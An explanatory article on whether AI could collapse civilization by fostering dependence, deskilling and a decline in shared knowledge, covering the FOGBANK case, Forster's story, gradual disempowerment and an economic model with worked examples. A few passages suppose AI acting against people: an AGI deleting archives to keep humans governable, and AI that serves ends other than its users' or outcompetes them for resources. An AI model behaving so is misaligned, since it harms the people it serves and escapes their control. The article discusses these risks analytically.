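# Could AI cause civilizational collapse by absorbing or erasing human knowledge?

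## What the scenario claims, and what it means to lose knowledge

The collapse scenario is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could bring down a civilization without attacking it. In this scenario, people hand over their knowledge, languages and technical skills to AI systems, which are cheaper and often better, and stop practising and teaching the skills themselves. Eventually the society breaks down, or cannot recover from a shock such as a long power cut, because nobody alive knows how to do what the machines did. Proponents of the scenario often compare it with the loss of the Library of Alexandria, a collection of scrolls in ancient Egypt.

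The full claim appears mainly in essays and on websites. *How Automation Gradually Erases Civilizational Knowledge*, an unsigned web page with an AI-assisted summary, is one of the plainest statements of it. In its scenario, narrow AI systems, each better than people at one particular skill, continue to spread. None of them has to be hostile or superintelligent. As a system takes over a skill, fewer people practise it, until no human has the expertise. Each step looks like progress and does little harm on its own.

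*The Twilight of Wisdom*, an online essay, describes a deliberate attack on knowledge. In its thought experiment, an artificial general intelligence, a machine at least as capable as a person in every area, cuts internet connections, locks libraries and deletes archives, perhaps to keep people easy to govern. Whether this could happen depends on the machine's goals and power, and hardly at all on how people learn and forget. The slow version, in which no one destroys knowledge on purpose, depends on the nature of knowledge itself.

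Scholars have mostly defended narrower claims. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026), a paper on replacing workers with AI, comes closer than most to the full claim, warning of a society that "no longer knows how to sustain what it still depends on". However, the evidence in its conclusion comes from software development, where AI output is uneven and still needs human judgment, checking and maintenance. The paper extrapolates from programmers to a whole society, and it presents that extrapolation as a conditional, with an "if".

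### Recorded and tacit knowledge

Recorded knowledge is stored in texts, data, drawings and code, and anyone can copy it. For example, a student can copy James Clerk Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism from a textbook without a physicist's help, and the copy is as good as the original.

Tacit knowledge is skill that practitioners find hard to write down and that they pass on by working alongside learners. An often-told example is FOGBANK, a classified material in American nuclear weapons. According to *How humanity forgot more than it ever knew*, an anonymous forum post researched and drafted with the help of AI, the US National Nuclear Security Administration discovered in 2000 that it could no longer make the material. The plant had closed in 1993, nearly everyone who knew the process had retired or left, and the paperwork was missing or incomplete. By the post's figures, engineers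 took five years and spent over $69 million to work the process out again. The new material still failed its first tests because modern purification had removed an impurity the original depended on, and nobody had written down which impurity it was or why it mattered.

That last detail doesn't quite fit the definition of tacit knowledge. If no worker at the old plant knew about the impurity, part of the "knowledge" lay only in the plant's materials and routines, and a complete transcript of everything the workers knew would not have preserved it. The engineers eventually recovered the process, but they had money, laboratories and the support of a functioning state.

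Copying protects recorded knowledge against almost any local disaster. It does much less for tacit knowledge, which lasts only as long as some people keep practising the skill and others are learning it.

### Four ways to lose knowledge

Writers on AI use "losing knowledge" for at least four different outcomes, and often slide from one to another within a page.

The most familiar kind of loss is the destruction of a record, when fire, war, neglect or a deleted server leaves no copy. This still happens on a small scale. *The Twilight of Wisdom* cites a study that found 176 open-access journals missing from their publishers' websites after about two decades. A journal that vanishes from its publisher's site can still survive in an archive, and libraries keep duplicate copies of journals to guard against such losses.

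A record can also survive when nobody can use it. Archaeologists have many inscriptions from the Indus Valley Civilization, which flourished over four thousand years ago in what is now Pakistan and northwestern India, but nobody can read them. A modern equivalent would be a company that still owns its manuals but employs no one who can work from them. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, calls the human side of this "capability debris". Organizations often assume that people will resume the old work once the system is switched off. By then the skilled staff may have left, taking their tacit knowledge with them, and those who remain may no longer trust their own judgment. The paper draws on older research, notably Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". Bainbridge argued that operators are badly prepared to take over from a failed machine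 if it had been doing their routine work. This loss of skill among people who have let a tool do the work is usually called deskilling.

When knowledge narrows, every book remains readable, but people draw on a smaller and smaller part of what is there. The AI researcher Andrew Peterson calls this "knowledge collapse", which he defines as a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people (quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon*, 2026). *Narrowing the Horizon* traces the effect to two causes. AI models tend to give similar answers, and more and more people get their information through a few such models, since asking a chatbot is easier than visiting a library. People then stop encountering views that the models seldom repeat.

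In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar use "knowledge collapse" differently, to mean the state in which a community's stock of general knowledge has fallen to zero. General knowledge is knowledge useful to everyone, such as how a disease works. MIT Stone Center's plain-language summary of the work, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), explains that good AI advice would not make up for the loss, because advice fitted to one person's case becomes useless once the general understanding needed to apply it has gone. This is closer to the manual that nobody can work from than to Peterson's narrowing.

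Finally, a society may become unable to work without a tool. The knowledge may be intact at first, but people no longer have another way to do the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organization that keeps both the legal authority and the physical means to switch an AI system off, and still finds it very hard to do so because finance, logistics or medicine now depends on it. On this view, whether people could take the work back in practice matters much more than their formal right to withdraw. The paper does not treat the outcome as inevitable. Fallback systems, experts kept on staff and rehearsed procedures for changing over all make it easier to stop.

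If this kind of dependence goes far enough, it becomes enfeeblement, in which humanity loses the ability to govern and provide for itself because it has delegated too much to machines. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, suggests that there may be a point past which this is practically impossible to reverse, even if people recognize the risk. Whether such a point exists is unknown. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) derives one from a set of equations. In that model, once AI performance passes a critical level, human skill can sink toward zero and stay there, and a society that delegates for a decade needs centuries of practice without AI to recover. The threshold follows from the form of the equations, and by the paper's own account, no one has observed it. The figure of centuries therefore comes from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of how fast real people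 relearn a craft.

### Which losses could amount to collapse

Civilizational collapse means a large, lasting loss of a society's population, institutions and technical capacity. Slower scientific progress or poorer public debate would not qualify.

Some writers define collapse more loosely. The essayist Samo Burja, whom Charles Hugh Smith quotes on his Substack, describes civilizational collapse as "a low-grade but constant loss of capabilities and knowledge." That definition may suit his subject, the compartmentalization of knowledge inside large organizations. But if a steady loss of knowledge already counts as collapse, the AI scenario's conclusion follows from its first premise. The stricter definition separates cause from effect, so a defender of the scenario has to show how losing knowledge would lead to deaths, failed institutions and lost industries.

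By the stricter measure, narrowing alone does not cause collapse. A country whose citizens all repeat the same few opinions can still run its waterworks, though it may cope worse with a new problem. Destroying records causes collapse only in an extreme case, where every copy of something vital disappears along with the people who know how to do it. While engineers still know how to run a power station, losing its manuals causes only expense and inconvenience.

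That leaves records nobody can use and dependence on a tool, which are most dangerous together. A dependent society gets by while the tool works, and can get by after it fails if enough people can use the manuals to take over. It would collapse only if the tool failed in functions that keep people fed, warm and healthy, no substitute was available, and supplies ran out before people relearned the work. The breakdown would be quick, even if people had lost the knowledge over generations.

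Even *When Intelligence Becomes Infrastructure*, a sympathetic essay, does not predict that. It coins the term "AI Withdrawal Shock" for a rapid fall in the performance of institutions that have lost the AI they rely on. In one of its examples, an energy network is physically undamaged but hard to operate because its managers have delegated fault detection and emergency response to AI. But the essay holds that the immediate loss of AI "would not necessarily destroy civilisation". The severity of the shock would depend on factors including how deeply AI had entered critical functions and how much independent human expertise remained.

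### How a language model takes in what people know

Training a language model leaves the source material where it was, although the word "absorb" suggests that the material is removed.

A large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. To train one, developers gather copies of vast amounts of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then measures the error, usually as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7, while a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program shifts the weights slightly in the direction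 that reduces the error and goes on to the next batch of text. A full training run may cover trillions of tokens.

The training procedure doesn't explicitly require a model to learn facts, but facts help it predict text. A model that reliably completes "The capital of Mongolia is" with the right name must encode something about Mongolia in its weights. In that limited sense, it has absorbed knowledge.

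Training leaves the source texts intact, because developers work from copies and the library or website keeps its own. The weights are also a poor replacement for the originals. A model usually has far fewer weights than its training text has tokens, so it cannot keep everything word for word. It may reproduce a famous poem exactly because the poem appears thousands of times in the data, but it may lose a finding from one obscure report or garble it in equally confident prose. Nobody can look up Mongolia in the weights, because the information is spread across a great many numbers that each contribute to many answers. The ordinary way to retrieve it is to run the model, ask a question and check the reply against another source.

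The training text itself covers only part of what people know. Gleeson's *AI's Incomplete Knowledge Base* quotes a description of the limits of Common Crawl, a widely used archive of web pages: the automated crawler favors sites that many other sites link to, the collection leans heavily toward English, and a growing number of sites, including Facebook and the *New York Times*, block the crawler from most or all of their pages. A good deal of knowledge was never online. In *Generative AI has access to a small slice of human knowledge*, Dennison, who studies the design of responsible AI at Cornell University, describes growing up with traditional remedies as part of daily life and later realizing that the seemingly all-knowing internet has huge gaps. The herbal preparations of Dennison's father may or may not have worked (Dennison finds it hard to believe that they did), but either way, a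 model cannot absorb what nobody has put into its training data. The worry is that people who rely on models will never come across such knowledge.

### The further step the scenario needs

Since training removes nothing by itself, the scenario needs something more to get from a trained model to a loss of knowledge. Its defenders propose three routes:

- **Dependence.** People let AI do the work, lose the skill, and cannot take the work back when the AI fails or its owner withdraws it.
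- **Lost incentive.** People who can get good advice on their own case from AI stop making the effort to learn, and that effort was also what renewed the knowledge everybody shares.
- **Crowding out.** AI-written text becomes so common that it buries or replaces the human record, and later models trained on it lose diversity and accuracy, a degradation that researchers call model collapse.

The dependence route leads most directly to the dangerous combination of a failed tool and manuals that nobody can use. The lost-incentive route has the most explicit economic theory behind it, a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar. A critical appraisal, *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), accepts that the model describes a real risk but stresses that its central result depends on how strongly people cut back their own effort when AI improves, which the three economists did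 not measure.

Crowding out starts with the spread of AI-generated material, which is already visible. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) cites studies that find such material common in Wikipedia, news articles and scientific papers, so future models will train on a mixture of human and machine text. *Knowledge black hole*, an essay on a personal website, argues that there is also an economic cause, because the audience for original writing has shrunk sharply, which reduces the income of independent writers, journalists and specialists and means less new work enters the record. That argument involves two of the routes, since writers stop because they lack an incentive, and machine text can fill the gap they leave.

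## The argument that AI absorbs what people know and leaves them dependent

Writers were describing dependence on machines long before language models existed. They have set out parts of the argument in fiction, risk papers and blog posts, and few of them state all of it. Assembled in its strongest form, it has six premises:

1. AI gives most people better access to knowledge than any other source they have.
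2. People and institutions therefore stop maintaining the alternatives, such as trained staff, reference works and manual procedures.
3. Fewer and fewer people can do the work unaided.
4. AI also comes to run the diagnosis and repair of other systems, including the ones it needs in order to run.
5. The AI then fails, its owner withdraws it, or it serves ends other than its users' own.
6. Society cannot restore what it had before the interruption does lasting damage.

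If all six hold for the functions that keep people alive, civilizational collapse follows.

Premise 1 is the closest to an observation. People have taken up AI very quickly. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Intellectual Debt After Generative AI*, cites a British survey which found that students' use of generative AI for assessed work is now almost universal. Heavy use doesn't prove that AI's answers are better than a teacher's or a library's, but the argument requires only that AI is good enough, and so much quicker, that people choose it.

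Premise 2 rests on incentives, and most of it is a forecast. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls one of these incentives "anticipatory disinvestment". Once firms and workers expect a machine to take over a task, they have less reason to invest in the human skill, even if the machine can't yet do the task. For example, a medical student who expects AI to read X-rays by the time she qualifies may choose another specialty, and her hospital may stop paying for the training post. The resulting shortage of radiologists would then give the hospital a reason to buy the software.

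The incentive to drop alternatives to AI grows as AI improves. Sergey Kaminov's essay *When Intelligence Becomes Infrastructure* calls this the "aligned AI paradox", because a parallel human workforce looks more wasteful as AI becomes safer and more dependable. A utility that has paid for an unused manual control room for ten years will have trouble defending the expense. If Kaminov is right, making AI more reliable would not remove the danger of dependence and could make it worse.

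Researchers have studied deskilling in particular tasks, but Premise 3 is a forecast for whole professions. Its defenders add that the loss would be hard to see. Kaminov borrows a distinction from Pascal Montagnon between augmentation, where AI strengthens thinking that a person still does, and substitution, where AI does the thinking instead. Suppose one student builds an argument and asks AI to attack it, while another asks AI for the argument and edits the wording. Their essays may look equally good, so a teacher who sees only the essays can't tell which student has learned to argue. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that people may lose the ability to recognize bad advice from an AI system, in which case they wouldn't notice the decline either.

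Premise 4 separates AI from earlier tools that people depend on. When a water pump breaks, the engineer who repairs it can still think without it. Kaminov also forecasts that people will come to manage electricity, telecommunications, software and logistics through AI, so that losing AI would also remove their ability to repair those systems.

Brief failures of AI services are common, but premise 5 requires a long and widespread one, which has not happened. Kaminov lists war, sanctions, cyberattack, chip shortages and a provider's decision to withdraw access among the possible causes. Defenders of the argument can reply that one such failure would be enough. If the chance of one were 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

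Premise 6 is also a forecast, and the conclusion depends on it more than on any other premise. Kaminov proposes testing it by asking whether an organization or a country could carry on its essential functions, safely if slowly, without its most capable AI for a week, a month or a year. A society that could manage for a year has time to retrain people or find another system, but one that couldn't manage for a week may not.

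The argument needs all six premises to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. The 80 percent figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real probabilities.

### From Forster's Machine to enfeeblement

The English novelist E. M. Forster put most of these premises into a short story, *The Machine Stops* (1909). His characters live alone in small underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies light, air, music and conversation. Its designers are long dead. They left full directions, and each of their successors has mastered a portion of them, but "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole" (HILOBROW, *The Machine Stops (8)*, online reprint).

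The record in Forster's story survives, but no one is left who can use all of it. The Machine has a Mending Apparatus that repairs its other parts, but as faults multiply, the officials in charge admit that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. Later, in the instalment reprinted as HILOBROW's *The Machine Stops (10)* (2015), the air turns foul and the light dims, and the authorities ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to study the workings of the central power station, which is in France.

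Forster made the collapse in his story easier to bring about by having the whole world depend on a single Machine with no backup. Even so, some people live on the surface without the Machine, and they are still there when it stops.

The condition of Forster's characters is now called enfeeblement, a term from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose 2019 book *Human Compatible* pictured people as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) argues that a focus on lost know-how misses a worse loss, that of the capacity to care, which means being drawn to things that matter, putting them into words, committing to them and looking after them with other people. A society could lose that capacity while its waterworks ran perfectly, so Rousse's version of enfeeblement concerns whether life remains worth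 living and doesn't by itself make collapse more likely.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) used the word more broadly, for people becoming physically or mentally weaker because of AI's help or interference. It also proposed catching the problem early by continuing to measure attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory, interpersonal skills and physical health. These measures would detect a general decline but could miss the disappearance of a specialized skill, such as knowing how to restart a blast furnace.

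*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, describes how competition could lead to this dependence. A company that keeps its human workers after its rivals have switched to AI is like a clothing manufacturer using manual looms against industrial ones. As AI makes society faster and more complicated, using more AI may be the only practical way to cope. People who don't need skills to make a living then have little reason to acquire them, and eventually they no longer understand how civilization works. The paper compares the result to the film *WALL-E*, in which machines look after idle humans aboard a spaceship.

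The same paper adds that many people may not want an easy off switch for an AI that runs a power grid or the internet, because the switch could make the service less reliable. The paper's account of how each step could follow from the last is plausible, but its passage on enfeeblement doesn't estimate how likely the steps are or how long they would take. The passage covers dependence and loss of control, but not what would happen if the AI then failed.

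*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) extends the argument to decisions about people's own lives. As AI gets smarter, people hand over more choices, until deciding for themselves would only bring worse results. The paper compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court puts one person in charge of another's affairs. The comparison suggests another obstacle to recovery. Like someone under a conservatorship, a profession that wanted its work back from AI would have to convince others of its competence while having few chances to exercise it.

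### Gradual disempowerment does not require forgetting

The central claim of *Gradual Disempowerment* concerns influence, though the paper can look like the scholarly version of the same story. Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, and they attribute much of this to these systems needing people. Workers receive about 60 percent of US economic output as pay, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of output. A person can buy coffee because other people grow, ship and brew it for money, and because the buyer can earn money by doing something useful. Governments also need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers, which gives citizens some power over them.

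If AI does the work more cheaply, this power weakens even where the law stays the same. The paper's closest existing example is the rentier state, a country whose government lives largely on income such as oil revenue. Such a government depends less on taxpayers, so it has less need to listen to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could be in the same position. Redistribution would help people who had lost their wages, but it would also make them dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

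People could lose their bargaining power without forgetting anything. This would happen in a country where every adult can farm, wire a house and follow a chemistry textbook, but AI does all three at a tenth of the cost. In the collapse scenario, the damage comes when the machines stop, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about a society in which the machines keep running and no longer need people.

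The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may be rich and well looked after, but their share of economic and political influence shrinks toward zero. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy still produces a great deal, because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy or because markets stop maintaining the supply chains people need to survive. Absolute disempowerment could amount to civilizational collapse for humans, but the cause would be lost power and income rather than lost knowledge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also lists permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome, which could happen without extinction or a conventional collapse, while people are still numerous and prosperous.

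*Gradual Disempowerment* supports parts of the dependence argument. Anticipatory disinvestment is a reason to believe premise 2, and if institutions drift away from human interests, that is one way AI could serve other ends, as in premise 5. The paper offers little support for premise 6 because its argument doesn't depend on it.

### The full claim in essays and blog posts

Yabir Garcia's blog post "The New Dark Ages", which reached the programmers' forum Hacker News in early 2026, is one of the recent essays that do extend the argument to the loss of civilization. In the sentences that readers quote in a copy of the discussion on the site frontpage, Garcia argues that language models are now a source of truth for many people, who are "rewiring" themselves to use models in place of books and original sources. He also predicts that books will become scarce and only the wealthy will have them.

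Most of the readers who replied were unconvinced. One objected that only a small minority ever read books or original sources, and that researchers are unlikely to start relying entirely on language models. The first point does little to weaken the dependence argument, because a society can run its power stations and hospitals as long as its specialists read the technical manuals, even if most people never do. The argument depends on whether those specialists stop, and Garcia's claim about the general public doesn't show whether they will. His prediction about books is harder to defend, because anyone can copy a book cheaply.

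*When Intelligence Becomes Infrastructure* is the most careful of these essays. Kaminov says that it offers a conceptual framework and no new data, and that the evidence on long-term cognitive change is preliminary. Its most useful addition is the political point that people who rent their intelligence from a few companies or foreign states can lose it because the owner decides to withdraw it, as well as by accident. The owner may not even have to withdraw it, because a government that can't do without a foreign AI service will think carefully before offending the country that controls it. That would be a serious loss of independence, though well short of collapse.

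Tabor's essay, *The Twilight of Wisdom*, compares a thought experiment about a machine that deletes archives with the loss of the library at Alexandria and of the House of Wisdom in medieval Baghdad. But Tabor also writes that people rebuilt and rediscovered knowledge after both losses, which premise 6 says a dependent society could not do. The comparison also fits the dependence argument poorly, because the loss at Alexandria was a loss of records, and a dependent society might still have its records.

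### Intellectual debt and machine-written code

A society can also come to rely on knowledge that no human ever had. In 2019 the internet law scholar Jonathan Zittrain used the term "intellectual debt" for relying on an answer because it works, without knowing why. O'Sullivan traces the metaphor to the programmer Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared releasing a first version of some code to borrowing money. The programmers get something useful early and repay the debt by improving the code as they come to understand the problem better. If they don't, the interest is the time they spend working around its faults.

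Zittrain's example of this debt was aspirin, which companies sold for most of a century before anyone could explain how it relieved pain. Selling it was still worthwhile, because it helped people in the meantime and researchers eventually found the explanation. Zittrain worried that machine learning would make such debts accumulate much faster. A model may predict which patients will fall ill without giving doctors an explanation they can check, so they have no way of knowing when the prediction will stop working.

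O'Sullivan argues that generative AI has made taking on intellectual debt routine. Institutions used to have to buy a predictive system, fit it into their work and decide what to ask it. Now anyone can take on a small intellectual debt by asking a chatbot to write a report. A finished report also used to be fairly good evidence that its writer understood the subject, but it no longer is.

The dependence argument is mainly about whether a society would still have people who could explain the answers it relies on. Pharmacologists could work out how aspirin works because they had the training to do so. If a society relies on unexplained answers and also stops training the people who could explain them, it can't work out what went wrong when an answer fails. It would be worse off than the engineers who had to rediscover FOGBANK, since they at least had the training to investigate the problem.

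Such debts could grow fastest in software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic sells Claude. It also doesn't show how much of the code Anthropic's engineers read or could repair without Claude, which matters more for dependence than who wrote it. Kaminov describes the case to worry about, in which a company stops keeping documentation for human readers because its coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software, can interpret the code directly. Years later, the company has too few engineers who understand its code.

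### A power grid, premise by premise

An electricity grid shows what the whole argument would require in practice. Operators must match supply to demand from moment to moment. If the two differ too much, equipment disconnects to prevent damage, and the failure can spread. After a total blackout, engineers carry out a "black start". They start a few power stations that need no outside electricity, then reconnect lines and customers in stages, because adding too much demand at once could bring the grid down again.

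Suppose that an AI system predicts demand and faults better than the control-room staff do (premise 1). The grid company hands the work over to it and, after some years without trouble, stops rehearsing black starts by hand (premise 2). At first, the company has 60 engineers who could carry out a manual black start. Each year, 5 percent of those remaining leave and are not replaced. About 21 are left after 20 years and about 8 after 40 years, most of them long out of practice (premise 3).

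Meanwhile, the AI has taken over maintenance (premise 4). It orders parts, schedules repairs and adjusts the settings that determine when equipment disconnects. The new settings work better than the old ones, but nobody has asked why, so the company has taken on an intellectual debt.

Then a storm blacks out the whole country (premise 5). The data centers that run the AI have backup generators, but the fuel runs out before repair crews can clear the damaged lines. The AI then has no power, so people can't use it to find out how to restart the grid.

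The country's recovery depends on the eight engineers (premise 6). If each could train two others in three years, and the trainees then taught at the same rate, there would be 24 after three years and 72 after six. But water pumps, refrigerators and fuel stations begin to fail within hours or days, so retraining would come far too late. The eight would have to restart the grid with the skills and manuals they already had. If they could make sense of the settings, or restore the old ones, the country would have a terrible few weeks. Otherwise, people would start to die for lack of clean water, heat and medicine.

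Even then, the disaster would remain national if neighboring countries had kept those skills, because their engineers could come and help.

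## The argument that better AI removes the incentive to learn

According to the dependence argument, people will let their skills lapse once AI can do the work. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper from February 2026, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar show how this could follow from ordinary self-interest. In their model, well-informed people study exactly as much as is in their own interest, yet under some conditions the community's general knowledge still dwindles to nothing. The paper is theoretical and has no new data, and the MIT center that published it says its working papers are not peer reviewed.

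### What people learn for themselves and for everyone else

The economists distinguish general knowledge from context-specific knowledge about one person's case, such as a patient's symptoms. The two are complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable. A list of symptoms is little use to someone who doesn't know how diseases work, and a doctor who does know can help more after examining the patient.

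People often pick up both kinds of knowledge at once. A woman who reads about investing to plan her retirement learns how bonds work and how much risk she can stand. Some of what she learns reaches other people and adds a little to what the community knows, but nobody pays her for that contribution, so she ignores it when she decides how hard to study. The paper's own example is a programmer who tracks down a rare bug. She gains a great deal from fixing her own system and very little from explaining the fix on a public forum, although the explanation could help many programmers.

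Agentic AI gives advice tailored to one person's situation or carries out tasks for that person, such as choosing investments and making the trades. People who study to make their own investment decisions also produce general knowledge that others can use. An investor with good AI advice makes better decisions than before but reads less and passes less on to others. The next group of investors inherits a smaller stock of general knowledge, which makes their own study less worthwhile, so they study even less.

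### The two equations

Each person in the model estimates two quantities. The first is the same for everyone and drifts at random from period to period, as markets change and new diseases appear. Knowing this quantity represents general knowledge. The second is specific to each person and represents her own case. An estimate succeeds if it is within one unit of the true value. Every period, a new cohort replaces the old one and inherits all the public information that earlier cohorts produced.

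The economists measure knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. At precision τ, the chance that an estimate succeeds is G(τ) = 2Φ(√τ) − 1, where Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z. A precision of 1 gives a 68 percent chance of success, and a precision of 4 gives 95 percent. The slope of G is g(τ) = φ(√τ)/√τ, where φ is the height of the bell curve. This slope is the gain in the chance of success per unit of added precision. It shrinks as precision rises, because someone who is nearly always right has little to gain from further study.

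A person chooses the level of effort, e, at which the cost of a little more effort equals the benefit:

e^(α−1) = Δ_X · G(X) · λ_I · g(σ⁻² + λ_I·e + τ_A)

The left side is the cost of a little more effort. Total cost is e^α/α, and α is greater than 1, so effort gets harder the more of it a person makes. The symbols on the right are:

- X, the stock of general knowledge, measured as the precision of the community's estimate of the shared quantity;
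- Δ_X, the extra payoff from getting both estimates right, beyond what each is worth alone;
- λ_I, the precision about her own case that a person gains from one unit of effort;
- σ², the variation in people's cases, so that σ⁻² is the precision of a guess made before any study;
- τ_A, the precision of the AI's advice about her case, which is zero if there is no AI.

A larger stock of general knowledge raises G(X), and people study more. Better AI advice raises τ_A, which lowers g, and people study less.

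The second equation, the law of motion, gives the stock in the next period, X′:

X′ = [Σ² + 1/(X + λ_G·I·e)]⁻¹

Here λ_G is how much public information one unit of effort produces, I is the size of the group that pools it, and Σ² is how much the shared quantity drifts between periods. Effort adds λ_G·I·e to the stock, and then the drift makes part of it outdated. However hard people study, the stock can't exceed 1/Σ².

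Without drift, Σ² would be zero and the equation would reduce to X′ = X + λ_G·I·e, so the stock could never shrink. General knowledge declines in the model only because the world changes and too few people keep up with it, not because records are destroyed or earlier discoveries are forgotten. The model therefore suits fields like medicine, finance or software better than geometry, because their thirty-year-old knowledge is partly obsolete. It also leaves out tacit knowledge like that in the FOGBANK case, which can vanish even when the task stays the same.

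### When the stock can fall to zero

A community with no general knowledge stays that way because G(0) is zero, so study brings no benefit and nobody studies. This is knowledge collapse in the economists' sense. The important question is whether a community that starts with some knowledge can also reach this state.

The answer depends first on α. When the stock X is small, the effort needed to keep it from shrinking is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to the power 1/(2(α−1)). With α = 1.2, that power is 2.5, so halving the stock divides the effort needed by 4 but the effort people choose by about 5.7, and they fall further behind as the stock shrinks. With α = 2, the power is 0.5, so halving the stock divides the effort people choose by only 1.4, and a small stock grows back. Zero is locally stable only when α is below 1.25, which means that a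 community whose stock is close enough to zero will lose what remains.

The same condition can be stated as an elasticity, the percentage by which effort changes when its marginal benefit changes by 1 percent. In this model the elasticity is 1/(α−1), so a stable collapse requires an elasticity above 4, which is a very strong response. At an elasticity of 4, a 10 percent fall in the benefit of study would make people study about 34 percent less, and a 50 percent fall about 94 percent less.

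If α is below 1.25 and AI advice is not too accurate, a community's knowledge settles in the long run at either zero or a high level, depending on whether it starts below or above a tipping point between them. As the advice becomes more accurate, the high level falls and the tipping point rises until they meet and both disappear. Every community then ends with no knowledge, however much it had at the start. Near this threshold, a slight improvement in AI can reduce the long-run stock of knowledge from a substantial level to zero.

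If α is above 1.25, the response to AI is weak enough that there is no tipping point, and so no sudden collapse. Any community with some general knowledge settles at a single positive level. But better AI still gradually lowers that level, which approaches zero as the accuracy of the advice grows without limit.

The economists also analyze how AI affects welfare, which they define as a typical person's expected payoff once the stock of knowledge has settled. More accurate advice helps people directly but harms them by shrinking that stock. As the advice improves, the direct gain from further accuracy shrinks and the harm grows relative to it. Under a technical condition on how predictable people's cases are, welfare rises until the advice reaches a certain accuracy and falls after that. The best accuracy may be zero, in which case any AI advice lowers welfare in the long run.

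Better pooling of human knowledge, represented by a larger I, always raises the stock of knowledge, encourages study and lets a community withstand more accurate AI. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists professional networks, open repositories and internet search as ways to pool knowledge. But in very large communities the collapse threshold, the highest AI precision a community can withstand, grows only with the logarithm of I. With α = 1.2, pooling knowledge among ten times as many people would raise the threshold by only about 0.9.

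### A worked example

Comparing two imaginary communities, using invented numbers, shows how much depends on α. In both, σ², Δ_X and λ_I are 1 and Σ² is 0.1, so the stock can't exceed 10. AI advice then arrives with a precision of τ_A = 1, which is as much as a person knew about her own case before studying.

In the fragile community, α is 1.2 and λ_G·I is 2,000. Before AI, the stock settles at about 2.65. Each person's effort is about 0.00048, so together they add 2,000 × 0.00048, or about 0.96, in each period. This raises the stock to 3.61, and the drift brings it back to 1/(0.1 + 1/3.61), or about 2.65.

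When the AI arrives, the slope g falls from 0.242 to 0.104, or 43 percent of its old value. The elasticity of effort is 5, so the effort people put into study falls to 0.43⁵, or about 1.5 percent, of its old level, and the stock starts to fall.

| | Stock of general knowledge | Chance of a correct general estimate | Chance that both estimates are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2.65 | 90% | 61% |
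| First period with AI | 2.65 | 90% | 76% |
| After 10 periods | 0.74 | 61% | 52% |
| After 100 periods | 0.10 | 25% | 21% |

At first, the AI raises the chance of getting both estimates right from 61 to 76 percent, but after five periods that chance is slightly lower than it was before AI. The stock keeps falling slowly toward zero. After ten periods it is 0.74, barely above the 0.73 that would remain if everyone had stopped studying completely. The model doesn't fix the length of a period, so ten periods could be ten successive classes of medical students or ten human generations.

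A much weaker AI would eventually have had the same effect. The stock of knowledge can still settle at roughly 0.6 when τ_A is just below about 0.18, but above that value the high-knowledge state disappears and the stock falls toward zero.

In the sturdy community, α is 2 and λ_G·I is 1. The fragile community needs its much larger pool because its members make so little effort. With λ_G·I at 1, it would have no high-knowledge state even without AI. The same AI reduces effort in the sturdy community by about 59 percent, but the stock falls only from about 1.15 to 0.75. People's long-run payoff there, the chance of getting both estimates right minus the cost of effort, rises slightly, from about 0.50 to 0.52. The payoff peaks when τ_A is around 0.7 and falls to about 0.48 by τ_A = 2, which is lower than without AI.

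So the same AI leads to collapse in one community and a small improvement in the other. Collapse here means that one community loses its general knowledge, not that a civilization breaks down. The equations don't include deaths, failed institutions or lost industries. The harm would depend on the community, since losing general knowledge would lead investors to choose worse portfolios but doctors to make fatal mistakes.

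### How strongly do people cut back?

Nobody knows which community real professions resemble, because the economists did not measure the elasticity of effort. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, expect it to vary widely. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have licenses and reputations to protect and face legal liability, and many of them enjoy being good at their work. People who study only to get a task done, with nobody checking, may stop as soon as AI can do it. A single estimate for a whole economy would hide these differences.

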